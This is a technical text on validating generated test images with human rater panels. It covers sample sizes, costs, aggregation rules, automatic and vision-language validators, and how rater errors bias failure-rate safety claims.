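Whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers often want to measure the spread of answers. Most digits have one reading that nearly everyone accepts, and the tester wants to know that reading. The majority-vote results therefore apply more closely to digits, and they favour using more images. The distribution results are relevant to contested images, where the tester wants to know whether readers split 55–45 or 80–20.

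The simulations also overstate how informative a handful of items would be in an image test. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation because the worse model has noise added across all items. A real recognition system may read most 5s correctly and fail only on those with a curled lower stroke, and a test with ten images could easily include none of those.

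The simulated models also answer each item $K$ times, so a larger $K$ gives better estimates of both the models' and the raters' responses. Because an ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, an image panel would gain less from a large $K$.

### How many images a validity claim needs

Suppose a panel has accepted a large set of images, and the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of them are invalid. The tester can make this claim if new raters check 299 randomly chosen accepted images and find none invalid. The calculation is the same as for a rater's perfect score on known-answer images. With three raters per image, the check takes 897 ratings.

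| Claim: at most this share is invalid | Images to check, none invalid | Ratings at three each | Cost at HyNeA's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 87 | $8 |
| 5% | 59 | 177 | $16 |
| 2% | 149 | 447 | $41 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 | $82 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,985 | $817 |

The true share of invalid images has to be well below 1% for the set to have a good chance of passing. At 0.3%, the share left by a four-out-of-five rule in the earlier example with independent errors, the set would pass with no invalid images found only 41% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. A tester can allow for bad luck by deciding beforehand to accept one invalid image among 473, or two among 628. Adding images only after an invalid one turns up would make the 95% figure wrong.

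The new raters make mistakes as well. If each rater accepts 95% of valid images, a majority of three wrongly rejects 0.7% of them. A set of 299 valid images would then have an 89% chance of at least one false rejection, so it would usually fail. The tester should therefore show every rejected image to perhaps ten more people before counting it as invalid. Raters can also accept invalid images. If each rater accepts 20% of them, a majority of three catches only 90%, and the test needs 333 images instead of 299. An error shared by the whole panel would go unnoticed at any sample size.

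Comparing two generators can take even more images. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With one verdict per image, distinguishing 60% validity from 80% takes about 80 images per generator, 70% from 80% takes 290, and 75% from 80% takes about 1,090. With 100 images per generator, Riccio and Tonella could reliably detect differences of about 16 points or more, but could not reliably rank generators that were close together.

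### Asking a third rater only when two disagree

If two raters agree, a third can't change the majority verdict. A tester can therefore start with two and ask a third only about the images on which they split. At the 32% split rate for DeepXplore's house numbers, this takes 2.32 ratings per image instead of 3, so 299 images would need 694 ratings and cost $63 rather than $82.

Guimarães and Perona could have saved even more by asking a third rater only when the first two disagreed. They collected three ratings for each of 8,295 images, and all three raters agreed on 80.3% of them. When three answers split two to one, the first two differ two thirds of the time, so they would have needed a third rater for only about 13% of the images. This would have taken about 17,700 ratings instead of 24,885, without changing how they reached their verdicts.

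Stopping as soon as the verdict is certain also saves ratings under stricter rules. The figures below are for the earlier example with independent errors.

| Rule | Ratings if everyone answers | Average if raters stop early | Invalid share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3 | 2.16 | 4.3% |
| Unanimity of three | 3 | 2.37 | 0.4% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 3.30 | 2.4% |
| Four out of five | 5 | 3.66 | 0.3% |

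The four-out-of-five rule costs 22% more than always asking three people but reduces the invalid share from 4.3% to 0.3%. Errors shared between raters would make that reduction smaller, as they did in the earlier calculations.

Stopping early has some drawbacks. The tester has to run the survey in rounds, which takes longer. The extra raters would see only difficult images unless the tester mixed in some easy ones, and this may change how strictly they judge. Disputed images also get more answers than the others, which complicates agreement statistics. The simplest solution is to calculate agreement from the first two answers to every image.

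### What panels cost

Published panels vary greatly in size. The last column shows what each would cost at HyNeA's rate of 9 cents per rating, regardless of what the researchers paid.

| Study | Images | Ratings | Raters | Cost at HyNeA's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissl and colleagues, main survey | 44 | 440 | 20 | $40 |
| Riccio and Tonella | 1,080 | 2,160 | 220 | $196 |
| Maryam and colleagues | 1,819 | 3,638 | 364 | $331 |
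| Guimarães and Perona | 8,295 | 24,885 | 249 | $2,262 |

Even the largest of these panels is less precise than its size suggests, because Guimarães and Perona divided their images among 15 combinations of image generator and selection method, with 553 images for each. The margin of error on a single score is about 4 points. Their own method came first with all three generators, but with the newest one it led the runner-up by only 0.4 points, or about two images.

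Weissl and colleagues report a budget of about $250 for human ratings, compared with $40 for their main survey. Most of the rest probably went to a second survey, about the generator's settings. It averaged 6.3 valid responses for each of ten classes, and 71.6% of responses were valid. This implies about 88 responses, or $176 at $2 each. If a similar share of the main survey's responses were invalid, the two surveys together cost about $230.

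Exclusions on that scale also raise the cost of the 299-image check from $82 to $114, because the tester has to pay for about 1,250 ratings to get 897 usable ones. If the platform adds a fee of one third, the total is $152. This doesn't include the cost of the first panel, which accepted the images being checked. An automatic validator might reduce the number of images that people have to see, but it adds errors of its own.

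Whether $2 per survey is fair depends on how long the survey takes. In Guimarães and Perona's pilot, a session of 100 images took about 25 minutes including instructions, or 15 seconds per image. At that pace, HyNeA's 22 images and one attention check would take just under 6 minutes, and $2 would amount to about $21 an hour. Raters who needed twice as long would earn about $10 an hour. Maryam and colleagues write that they compensated raters appropriately, and Riccio and Tonella refer to adequate remuneration. Readers could judge such claims better if papers reported the amount paid and the median completion time.

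It is better to choose an hourly wage first, then use the pilot to work out the price per survey. At $15 an hour and 15 seconds per image, a rating costs about 6 cents. If the real survey takes longer than the pilot, the tester can pay a bonus to make up the difference.

Guimarães and Perona told raters that they would receive nothing if they took more than 50 minutes or failed to finish all their images. This rule prevents half-finished sessions, but someone who carefully judged 95 images and then ran out of time would have worked for free. It may also favour fast raters over careful ones. Paying for each completed image would be fairer and would cost little, at a few cents each.

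Experts change the calculation because their time costs much more than the images. If a radiologist charges $150 an hour and needs a minute per image, each rating costs $2.50 and the 897 ratings cost about $2,240. With images at 5 cents, the formula for the best $K$ gives one expert per image, even when experts often disagree. But with very few experts, researchers can't tell how much the result depends on who the experts were. Six radiologists who each judge 150 images cost about the same as three who each judge 299, apart from the effort of recruiting them. Using six halves the variance that comes from differences in strictness.

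## Extending human judgments to images nobody has rated

Baresi and colleagues generated 2.5 million pairs of road images. Three ratings for each pair would cost about $675,000 at HyNeA's rate, so people can judge only a small part of such a collection. Testers can extend those judgments to the rest by using them to set a limit on how much an image may change, having a program check each image, or putting the raters' questions to an AI model that accepts both pictures and text.

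### Limits on how much an image may change

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) looked for how much a photograph can be altered before people start to have trouble recognising what it shows. If people recognise cars as well through moderate frost as without it, a tester can add that much frost to any labelled photograph of a car and keep the label without asking anyone to check it.

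For each of eight kinds of change, such as blur, frost and brightness, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. About 2,000 participants viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each original and each altered version, which made 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

The researchers measured the size of a change with visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing score of how well a processed picture preserves the original:

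$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the picture. Then they grouped the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and smoothed the results. They used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each group with their accuracy on the originals. They set one limit at the amount of change where accuracy drops significantly, and another where people's answers to the altered pictures stop matching the answers to the originals. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on CIFAR-10.

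| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

These limits hold only for recognising cars in one kind of picture. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet photographs, and people could tolerate much less frost or compression in them. Hu and colleagues say that a limit can't be reused for a different kind of image. They found similar curves when they repeated the calculation on random subsets with 60% of the ImageNet pictures, but this is weaker support than it seems because they compared each subset with the full data, which contained it.

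The numbers are also not exact to the two decimal places reported. The "same answer" limit for contrast is 0.28 on ImageNet and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, the opposite of what we would expect from picture size, so chance probably played a part. The paper's worked example also gives the accuracy limit for brightness as 0.80, but its table gives 0.87.

The limit also tends to be more generous in a small study than in a large one, because a small drop in accuracy is hard to detect with few answers. If people recognise 95% of the originals, accuracy has to fall to 88% before the test finds a significant drop with 50 answers, but only to about 92% with 250.

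Even a precise limit would describe an average over many photographs, so some individual pictures below it may be unreadable. The limit would also be little help with the altered 5, because $\Delta_v$ suits changes such as noise, blur and lighting, which affect how clearly people see an object. A generator that closes the lower loop of a 5 changes few pixels, so $\Delta_v$ may stay low even though the digit is now a 6.

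### Validators that measure familiarity

DAIV and SelfOracle are automatic validators that do not need an original image for comparison. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the system under test. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images better when they resemble its training images, so both validators treat a large difference between an image and its reconstruction as a sign that the image is invalid.

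The two validators set their cut-offs differently. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors on the training images and picks a cut-off that very few of those errors should exceed (0.01% in Riccio and Tonella's study). DAIV also needs a set of images that certainly don't belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit reader, and chooses the cut-off that best separates those images from the training images.

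Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with their human raters, leaving out images on which the two raters disagreed. The average match was 78%, which they call good. But people had accepted most of these images, so a program that accepted everything would have done better:

| Validator | Matches people's verdict (914 images) | Invalid images rejected (of 95) | Valid images rejected (of 819) |
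|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 70% | 40 | 216 |
| SelfOracle | 81% | 29 | 107 |
| Accept everything | 90% | 0 | 0 |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house numbers from DeepJanus, but it rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers. Among the other 838 images, it accepted all 65 that people considered invalid.

DeepJanus's house numbers show why this happens. The tool draws digits as black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the colour photographs in the training data. People found 46 of the 76 images valid, but both validators rejected all 46. Both validators also accepted all ten of Sinvad's ImageNet images, including four that people had rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that the small details resembled those in the autoencoder's training data, but the whole was "an incoherent patch of disparate elements".

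Reconstruction error measures familiarity more than validity. That is a serious weakness in testing, because unfamiliar but readable images are often the ones on which a system fails. These validators also don't check whether an image keeps its label. DAIV accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, but of those that people found valid, only 9% still showed a 5.

Weissl and colleagues used a different automatic score for realism, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. They varied HyNeA's learning rate, which controls how strongly it alters an image, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between FID and human realism scores on ImageNet. They then used FID instead of human ratings for faces and driving scenes.

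The learning rate had nine settings. If the correlation was calculated from nine points, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. The correlation mainly shows that both scores get worse as the alterations get rougher, and nobody checked whether the same holds for faces or roads. FID also describes a whole set of images, so a tester can't use it to decide which ones to throw out.

### What "3%" means for a road validator

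Baresi and colleagues built a validator that checks only whether a restyled driving image still shows the same road as the original. A segmentation network marks the road in both images, and the validator scores how well the marked areas match, from 0 to 1. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.9 after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. Checking only the feature that should stay the same seems better than checking how familiar the image is, since an unusual forest beside the road doesn't make the image invalid.

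People reached a two-thirds consensus on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejects | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The paper's headline false-positive rate is 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. For a tester who uses the accepted images, the relevant rate is the share of accepted pairs that are invalid, which is 6% (3 of 51, with a 95% interval from 2% to 16%). The validator accepted 13% of the invalid pairs (3 of 23). Of the 36 pairs it rejected, 16 (44%) were valid.

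These percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. They took 54 that the validator had accepted and 54 that it had rejected. This is a sensible way to study both kinds of verdict, but a real batch is rarely split evenly. They report validity rates from 52% to 99% for their generation methods, apparently by the validator's own verdicts. Applying the rates from the human survey to batches like those gives very different results:

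| Share the validator accepts | Share of all images that are valid | Share of invalid images that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 70% | 10% |
| 80% | 84% | 30% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% |

The first row comes from 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.44 ≈ 0.70, where 0.94 and 0.44 are the valid shares of the accepted and rejected pairs. In the last row, the validator rejects so few images that it accepts nearly all the invalid ones. The figures are illustrations, because they apply rates pooled over three generation methods to each batch, and a method with 99% acceptance may well have a lower error rate than the others.

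Raters reached no consensus on 21 pairs, most of which the validator had rejected. Depending on how additional raters judged those pairs, the 70% in the first row could be anywhere from 60% to 79%, before allowing for the small sample.

### Sending only doubtful images to people

*An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024) describes a classifier trained to validate altered images, using several measures of how each one differs from its original. When the classifier's confidence is low, a person labels the pair, and the classifier learns from the label. Ghobari chose the measures separately for each dataset because cut-offs like those of Hu and colleagues and of Riccio and Tonella don't carry over to new data.

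The method reached 96% accuracy on pictures of power-grid equipment with artificial fog, rain and snow when people labelled 20% of the images. On altered CIFAR-10 pictures, people had to label 50% of the images for the same accuracy. If the human labels count as correct, the program misjudged about 5% of the power-grid images it judged alone and 8% of the CIFAR-10 images. A later paper on the approach, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), reports an average accuracy of 97% and an improvement of at least 12.9% over two earlier validators with the same amount of human work.

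Labels collected this way can't show how often the program is wrong when it is confident, because people see only the images it was unsure about. The tester still needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture in words, so a tester can give it the same form as the raters. In recent results, agreement with human panels varies widely. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the automatic judge gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as a majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), four judges rated the same 2,400 samples, and their agreement with expert labels ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.81.

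The judging method also affects how often a model agrees with people. On 117 questions about hard-to-see details, *GenOlympiad* reports 68% agreement when the model answered directly and 91% when the procedure first located the relevant evidence in the image. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports an overall rank correlation of 0.87 between a judge's scores and human labels, but agreement was weaker for writing inside images, which is a reason for caution with digits.

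Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, compared judges on 600 generated images, each with three human labels. The images were generated from prompts such as "a non-wooden bench", and an image passed only if it matched every part of its prompt. A majority of the raters accepted 206 images. One judge was the researchers' own pipeline of object detectors and other small vision models.

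| Judge | Kappa with human majority | Images accepted | Accepted, but people rejected | Rejected, but people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.74 | 201 | 32 | 37 |
| Detector pipeline | 0.72 | 221 | 46 | 31 |
| mPLUG, a much smaller model | 0.16 | 53 | 17 | 170 |

Qwen's total is within five images of the human total, although it got 69 images wrong.

A single human rater had a kappa of 0.66, lower than that of either of the top two programs, but the comparison favours the programs. Elfatairy and colleagues compared each program with the majority of all three raters, and each rater with only the other two, whose combined answer is noisier. Suppose every rater and the program are right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, with independent errors, and a coin flip settles ties. The program will then match its target 88% of the time and a rater will match theirs 82% of the time,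 although all of them are equally accurate. The researchers say that a higher score here doesn't make a program more reliable than a human.

Wording affects these judges too. When the question changed from whether a bench was wooden to whether it was non-wooden, all eight vision-language judges agreed less with people, with kappa falling by 0.01 to 0.19. The two questions have opposite answers, but Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for only 77.5% of the items. Testers should therefore validate the exact wording along with the model.

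### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A kappa of 0.74 doesn't tell a tester whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a direct comparison with the people it would replace. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each image, count how many of the remaining raters give the same answer as the model, and how many give the same answer as the rater who was left out.
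2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of images on which the model does at least as well as that rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model.
3. The model beats the rater if a significance test supports $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

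The allowance has a large effect on the result. Suppose the rater is closer to the others on 12 of 100 images, the model is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. Before the correction, the model fails to beat this rater with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.09) but easily beats them with 0.2 (p < 0.001). Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. This makes economic sense, but it makes the test most lenient in the fields where mistakes may be most serious.

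A 2025 study included six people's ratings of skin-lesion images. Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed all six raters, while GPT-4o outperformed none. The models did well on colour but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric, so testing a model on one question doesn't justify using it for another.

In this test, the same raters have to judge every item, which crowd panels rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test repeatedly resamples the images, draws three human answers for each and replaces one of the three with the model's answer. By default, the model passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the resamples, where $\alpha$ is Krippendorff's alpha:

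$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

The model may increase the disagreement by at most 10%. About 100 images were often enough. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

One dataset was the human labels for CIFAR-10 that Peterson and colleagues collected, which can be checked independently against the original labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Human alpha was 0.88, and to pass, a model could not lower it below 0.868. With step-by-step prompting, Gemini 3.7 Flash raised it to 0.90, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.74. Even a recent model can have trouble with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which is also the size of the house-number images.

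Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Many batches of test images would not qualify, including HyNeA's images and DLFuzz's digits.

Passing also means only that the model is about as good as one typical rater. In the earlier example with independent errors, a single rater accepted about twice as many invalid images as a majority vote of three raters. Asking the same model three times won't reduce its errors if it makes the same mistake each time.

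### When the judge and the system make the same mistake

Suppose that 100 logged failures include 40 readable 5s that the system classified as 6s. A judge that misreads 5% of readable digits, independently of the system, will throw out about two of them. A judge that makes the same mistake as the system on half of them will throw out 20 real failures, which makes the system look better than it is.

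There is good reason to expect models to share some errors. The networks in Cino and colleagues' study misclassified the same skin images far more often than independent errors would explain. Vision-language judges can also share a standard that people don't. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three of these judges compared pairs of images and said which gave stronger evidence of a value, or whether they were about the same. The judges agreed with each other 74% of the time (kappa 0.55) and the people 54% of the time (kappa 0.30), but the kappa between the judges' majority answers and the people's was only 0.15. People called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, and the judges did so in five.

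This result weakens a common argument for automatic judges, which is that they agree with each other. *GenOlympiad* treats agreement of over 96% between three judges as a sign that its procedure is robust. This shows that changing the judge would make little difference, but all three could still be wrong. The benchmark's comparison with people is better evidence that the judges are right.

Using a model from another developer may help. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, added a Claude model as a second judge because a GPT model had both drafted the reference descriptions and judged the answers. But models from different developers may still have learned from similar pictures.

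None of these comparisons measured how far a judge shares errors with the system under test. A tester can measure this by taking digits that a panel has confirmed as 5s and separating those the system read correctly from those it misread. If the judge misreads 4 of 100 digits in the first group and 18 of 100 in the second, its errors are linked to the system's. Some of those images may be harder for everyone, but the tester would still lose real failures. The tester should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on logged failures, since its accuracy on ordinary test images may be much higher.

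### Correcting a program with a human sample

A tester can use a program with known flaws to estimate what share of a batch is valid, provided that people rate a random sample of the same batch. The calculation for the road validator was a simple version of this. The program accepted 52% of the images, and correcting that figure with human verdicts on both accepted and rejected images gave an estimate of 70% valid.

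Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the program. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a form of the estimate with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Let $f$ be the program's verdict and $Y$ the panel's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. For $U$ unrated and $L$ rated images,

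$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \left(Y_j - \lambda f_j\right)$$

The first term uses the program's verdicts on the unrated images, and the second corrects them with the human answers. For any fixed $\lambda$, a biased program doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose that a batch has 10,000 images and a panel judges 400 at random. The program accepts 52% of the unrated images but happens to accept 55% of the sample, and the panel accepts 71.75% of the sample. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is

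$$0.5 \times 0.52 + (0.7175 - 0.5 \times 0.55) = 0.7025$$

The sample contained slightly too many images the program rates highly. Those images are usually valid, so the formula lowers the panel's figure by 1.5 points.

When there are many unrated images, the best $\lambda$ is approximately the share of program-accepted images that are valid minus the share of program-rejected images that are valid. For the road validator, this is 0.94 − 0.44 = 0.5. The 95% margin is then 3.8 points, compared with 4.5 for the panel alone, so the 400 panel verdicts give the same precision as about 560 would without the program. With $\lambda = 1$, the margin would be 4.6 points, slightly wider than for the panel alone.

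The more accurate the judge model, the fewer human verdicts a study needs. With the error rates of Qwen3-VL-32B in NegT2IBench, 400 panel verdicts would be as informative as about 850 without the judge. That is a useful reduction, but the study would still need many human verdicts, even though this judge agreed with the human majority more closely than any other in NegT2IBench.

The tester can save a little more human work by choosing images according to the program's verdict, as Baresi and colleagues did, and weighting the results afterwards. For the road validator, the best split uses about two thirds of the human verdicts on rejected images, because people disagree with the program much more often on those. With 400 human verdicts, this reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

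The correction adjusts the share of valid images but doesn't change the verdict on any individual image. If a tester retrained a system on the accepted road images, about 6% of them would still be invalid. The method also treats the panel's verdict as correct, so it reproduces any mistake the whole panel makes.

Each new generator needs its own sample of images rated by people. DAIV matched people's verdicts on 96% of DLFuzz's house-number images but only 39% of DeepJanus's, so a correction calculated from one set would be badly wrong for the other.

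## When a human panel can support a safety claim

A panel's verdicts can be good enough for one safety claim and misleading for another, so the tester should write down the claim before choosing the raters or the aggregation rule. If the claim is "this failure is real", the main danger is a false acceptance, because the panel may have accepted a scribble that has no correct reading. If the claim is "the system fails on at most 1% of readable digits", the main danger is a false rejection, which removes a real failure from the count and makes the system look safer than it is.

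### The same panel and two claims

Suppose a generator logs 300 failures. Of these images, 200 are valid and still show the intended digit, and 100 are invalid. Three raters judge each image. As in the earlier example with independent errors, each rater accepts 95% of valid images and 20% of invalid ones. The table also shows the results if the valid images are harder to read and each rater accepts only 80% of them.

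| Rule | Each rater accepts | Valid images kept | Invalid images kept | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% of valid images | 199 | 10 | 209 |
| Unanimity | 95% of valid images | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Majority | 80% of valid images | 179 | 10 | 190 |
| Unanimity | 80% of valid images | 102 | 1 | 103 |

Unanimity is the better rule for showing that failures are real. Fewer than 1% of the images it keeps are invalid, compared with about 5% for the majority rule. But there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 100 invalid images is accepted by all three judges, so a tester who wants to publish one striking failure should show that image to more people first.

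Requiring unanimity does much more harm to a claim about how often the system fails. With the harder images, it gives a count of 103 failures when there are really 200. Testers should also expect harder images, because the images a system gets wrong are often difficult for people too, as Cino and colleagues found with skin images.

Baresi and colleagues deliberately set a strict cut-off for their road validator. They regard a false rejection as less severe than a false acceptance because it mainly adds the time needed to find another valid image. This is right for a tester who is looking for failures and can always generate more images, but the rejected images may be the most important ones when the aim is to count failures.

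### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

The generator studies mostly asked people about images that the system had already misclassified. This is reasonable for comparing generators, but it can't show how often the system fails, because nobody judged the images it got right.

A search for failures can generate many images on which the system gives the expected answer. When Maryam and colleagues searched for misread handwritten digits with their VAE and the larger noise setting, the search took an average of 63 rounds of 15 new images each. The system therefore gave the expected answer on more than 900 images for every failure the panel saw.

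To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs a batch that the generator produced without stopping at failures. Suppose the batch has 1,000 images. The system misreads 300, of which 200 are valid, as before, and passes the other 700. If all 700 are valid, the system fails on 200 of 900 valid images, or 22%. If none of the 700 is valid, it fails on all 200 valid images, or 100%. The system can easily pass an invalid image, because it may answer 5 for a scribble whose expected label is 5.

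The panel doesn't have to judge all 700 passing images. If 600 of them are valid, the true failure rate is 25%. A random sample of 200 passing images would usually be enough to place the rate between about 24% and 26%, if raters made no errors.

Rater errors affect this rate in a less obvious way. The next table applies the same two rules to the full batch, assuming that raters accept 95% of the valid images that the system passed and either 95% or 80% of those it misread.

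| Rule | Valid misread images accepted by each rater | Failures kept | Passes kept | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 200 | 600 | 25.0% |
| Majority | 95% | 209 | 606 | 25.6% |
| Unanimity | 95% | 172 | 515 | 25.1% |
| Majority | 80% | 190 | 606 | 23.8% |
| Unanimity | 80% | 103 | 515 | 16.7% |

Requiring unanimity excludes many valid images even with the easier set, but it excludes failures and passes in about the same proportion, so the estimated rate barely changes. The estimate becomes inaccurate when raters reject failures more often than passes. A tester who reports a rate should therefore measure false rejections separately for failures and passes.

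This kind of bias can turn a failed safety test into a passed one. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the safety evidence for a road-sign detector. One requirement is to correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres. If the detector missed the sign in 600 of 10,000 such frames, its detection rate would be 94% and it would fail. But suppose a panel first discarded frames it found unreadable, removing a quarter of the missed frames and 2% of the others. That would leave 450 misses and 9,212 detections, raising the rate to 95.3%, and the same detector would pass.

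### Searched images and ordinary use

Even if the panel judges every image correctly, the failure rate applies only to the images in that batch. The generator searches for images likely to make the system fail, so the batch contains a different mix of images from the one the system will receive in use.

The number of misclassifications a generator finds can depend heavily on its search settings. Maryam and colleagues' VAE-based generator, tested on the same classifier each time, found a misclassification starting from 4 of 99 handwritten digits with the smaller noise setting and from every one of the 99 with the larger setting. Neither 4% nor 100% measures the classifier's failure rate on people's handwriting.

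The choice of conditions has a similar effect. Baresi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, a lane-keeping model, on images restyled according to written instructions. In conditions close to its training data, such as sunny afternoons, the model left the lane four times and had no collisions. Over the same number of simulated steps in less familiar conditions, such as dust storms and forests, it left the lane 66 times and had eight collisions. A tester could get almost any average between these two results by changing the share of unfamiliar conditions.

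If the tester knows how common each condition is, the results can be weighted. Let $w_k$ be the share of real inputs in condition $k$ and $f_k$ the failure rate in that condition. The overall rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose a digit reader fails on 25% of 5s with a curled lower stroke and on 0.5% of all other digits. If curled 5s make up 2% of real digits, it fails on about 1% overall. If they make up 6%, it fails on about 2%. The share of curled 5s has to come from field data, because adding raters can't establish it. The test images of curled 5s and of other digits also have to come from ordinary sampling, because a search for the worst curled 5s would inflate the 25%.

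A tester without good weights can make a separate claim for each condition. Hawkins does this for the sign detector, which must meet the same performance threshold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The verification data deliberately include extra images at the extremes, so an average over the whole set would be hard to interpret, but the result for heavy fog is still useful.

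### Matching the question and the raters to the claim

The question raters answer must match the safety claim. The stop-sign requirement counts frames in which a sign exists, but raters who answer "Can you see a stop sign?" are judging whether a sign is visible. A tester who keeps only the frames with a yes has replaced the requirement with an easier one. The visibility question would suit a narrower claim, such as "the detector finds 95% of the signs that people can see in its images".

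Raters also need to be competent at the specific question they are asked. The pictures in Hawkins's example came from German roads, and the developers had to remove signs that don't exist in the UK. German drivers could name every sign correctly and still accept some that aren't used in the UK. For a claim about British roads, it would be better to recruit people who know British signs and to check their knowledge with known-answer images.

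Raters shouldn't know how the system classified an image. Someone who learns that it classified the curled 5 as a 6 may look for a 6 and find one. This happens most easily when the system's mistake is plausible, and each rater who does it makes the panel more likely to dismiss a real failure. Hiding the system's answer isn't enough if every image in the survey is a failure, because raters may work that out. Mixing in passes prevents this, and they are also needed to calculate the failure rate.

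### Measuring errors on images of the same difficulty

A tester who knows how often the panel errs can correct its total. Let the panel accept a share $a$ of valid images and $b$ of invalid ones. If it keeps $K$ of $N$ images, the estimated number of valid images is

$$V = \frac{K - bN}{a - b}$$

When the valid images are hard, 103 failures remain under unanimity. The panel accepts 51.2% of those valid images and 0.8% of the invalid ones, and with these rates the formula recovers the true number, 200. If the tester had instead measured the panel on neat digits, where it accepts 85.7% of valid images, the formula would give 119. It would miss 81 real failures because the known-answer images were easier than the real ones.

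The correction also assumes that people misjudge the known-answer images in the same ways as the generated images. A second panel with different raters or a different form can test this, but it should judge random samples of both the rejected and the accepted images. In the example, the first panel rejected 197 of the 300 logged failures, and about 98 of those were real failures. A good second panel would find about 25 readable digits in a random sample of 50 rejected images, but almost no errors among the accepted ones.

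Physical evidence is better than agreement between two panels, because both panels can share a misconception. For road scenes, the tester can photograph signs in fog or at dusk, choosing signs whose type and position are already known, and see how often the panel gets them right. This checks the panel's judgment against known facts, though it doesn't prove that the panel is right about generated images.

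### Fixing the rules and carrying the uncertainty forward

The same set of answers can support different claims, depending on the rule for combining them. With the harder images, requiring unanimity gives 103 failures, requiring a majority gives 190, and keeping any image with at least one acceptance gives 247. If the tester applies each rule to the whole batch of 1,000 images, the failure rates are 17%, 24% and 28%. If the safety limit were 20%, a tester who chose the rule after seeing the answers could meet it by choosing unanimity. The tester should therefore fix the rule in advance, along with the wording, the grounds for excluding raters, the number of images and the safety limit.

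Publishing the splits shows readers how much the result depends on the rule. In this example, 144 of the 300 logged failures would get both acceptances and rejections. For a safety claim, a cautious approach is to count every split failure as real and leave every split pass out of the total, which gives a failure rate of 32%. If the system still meets its limit, the disputed images don't affect the claim. Otherwise, the tester knows which images need more raters.

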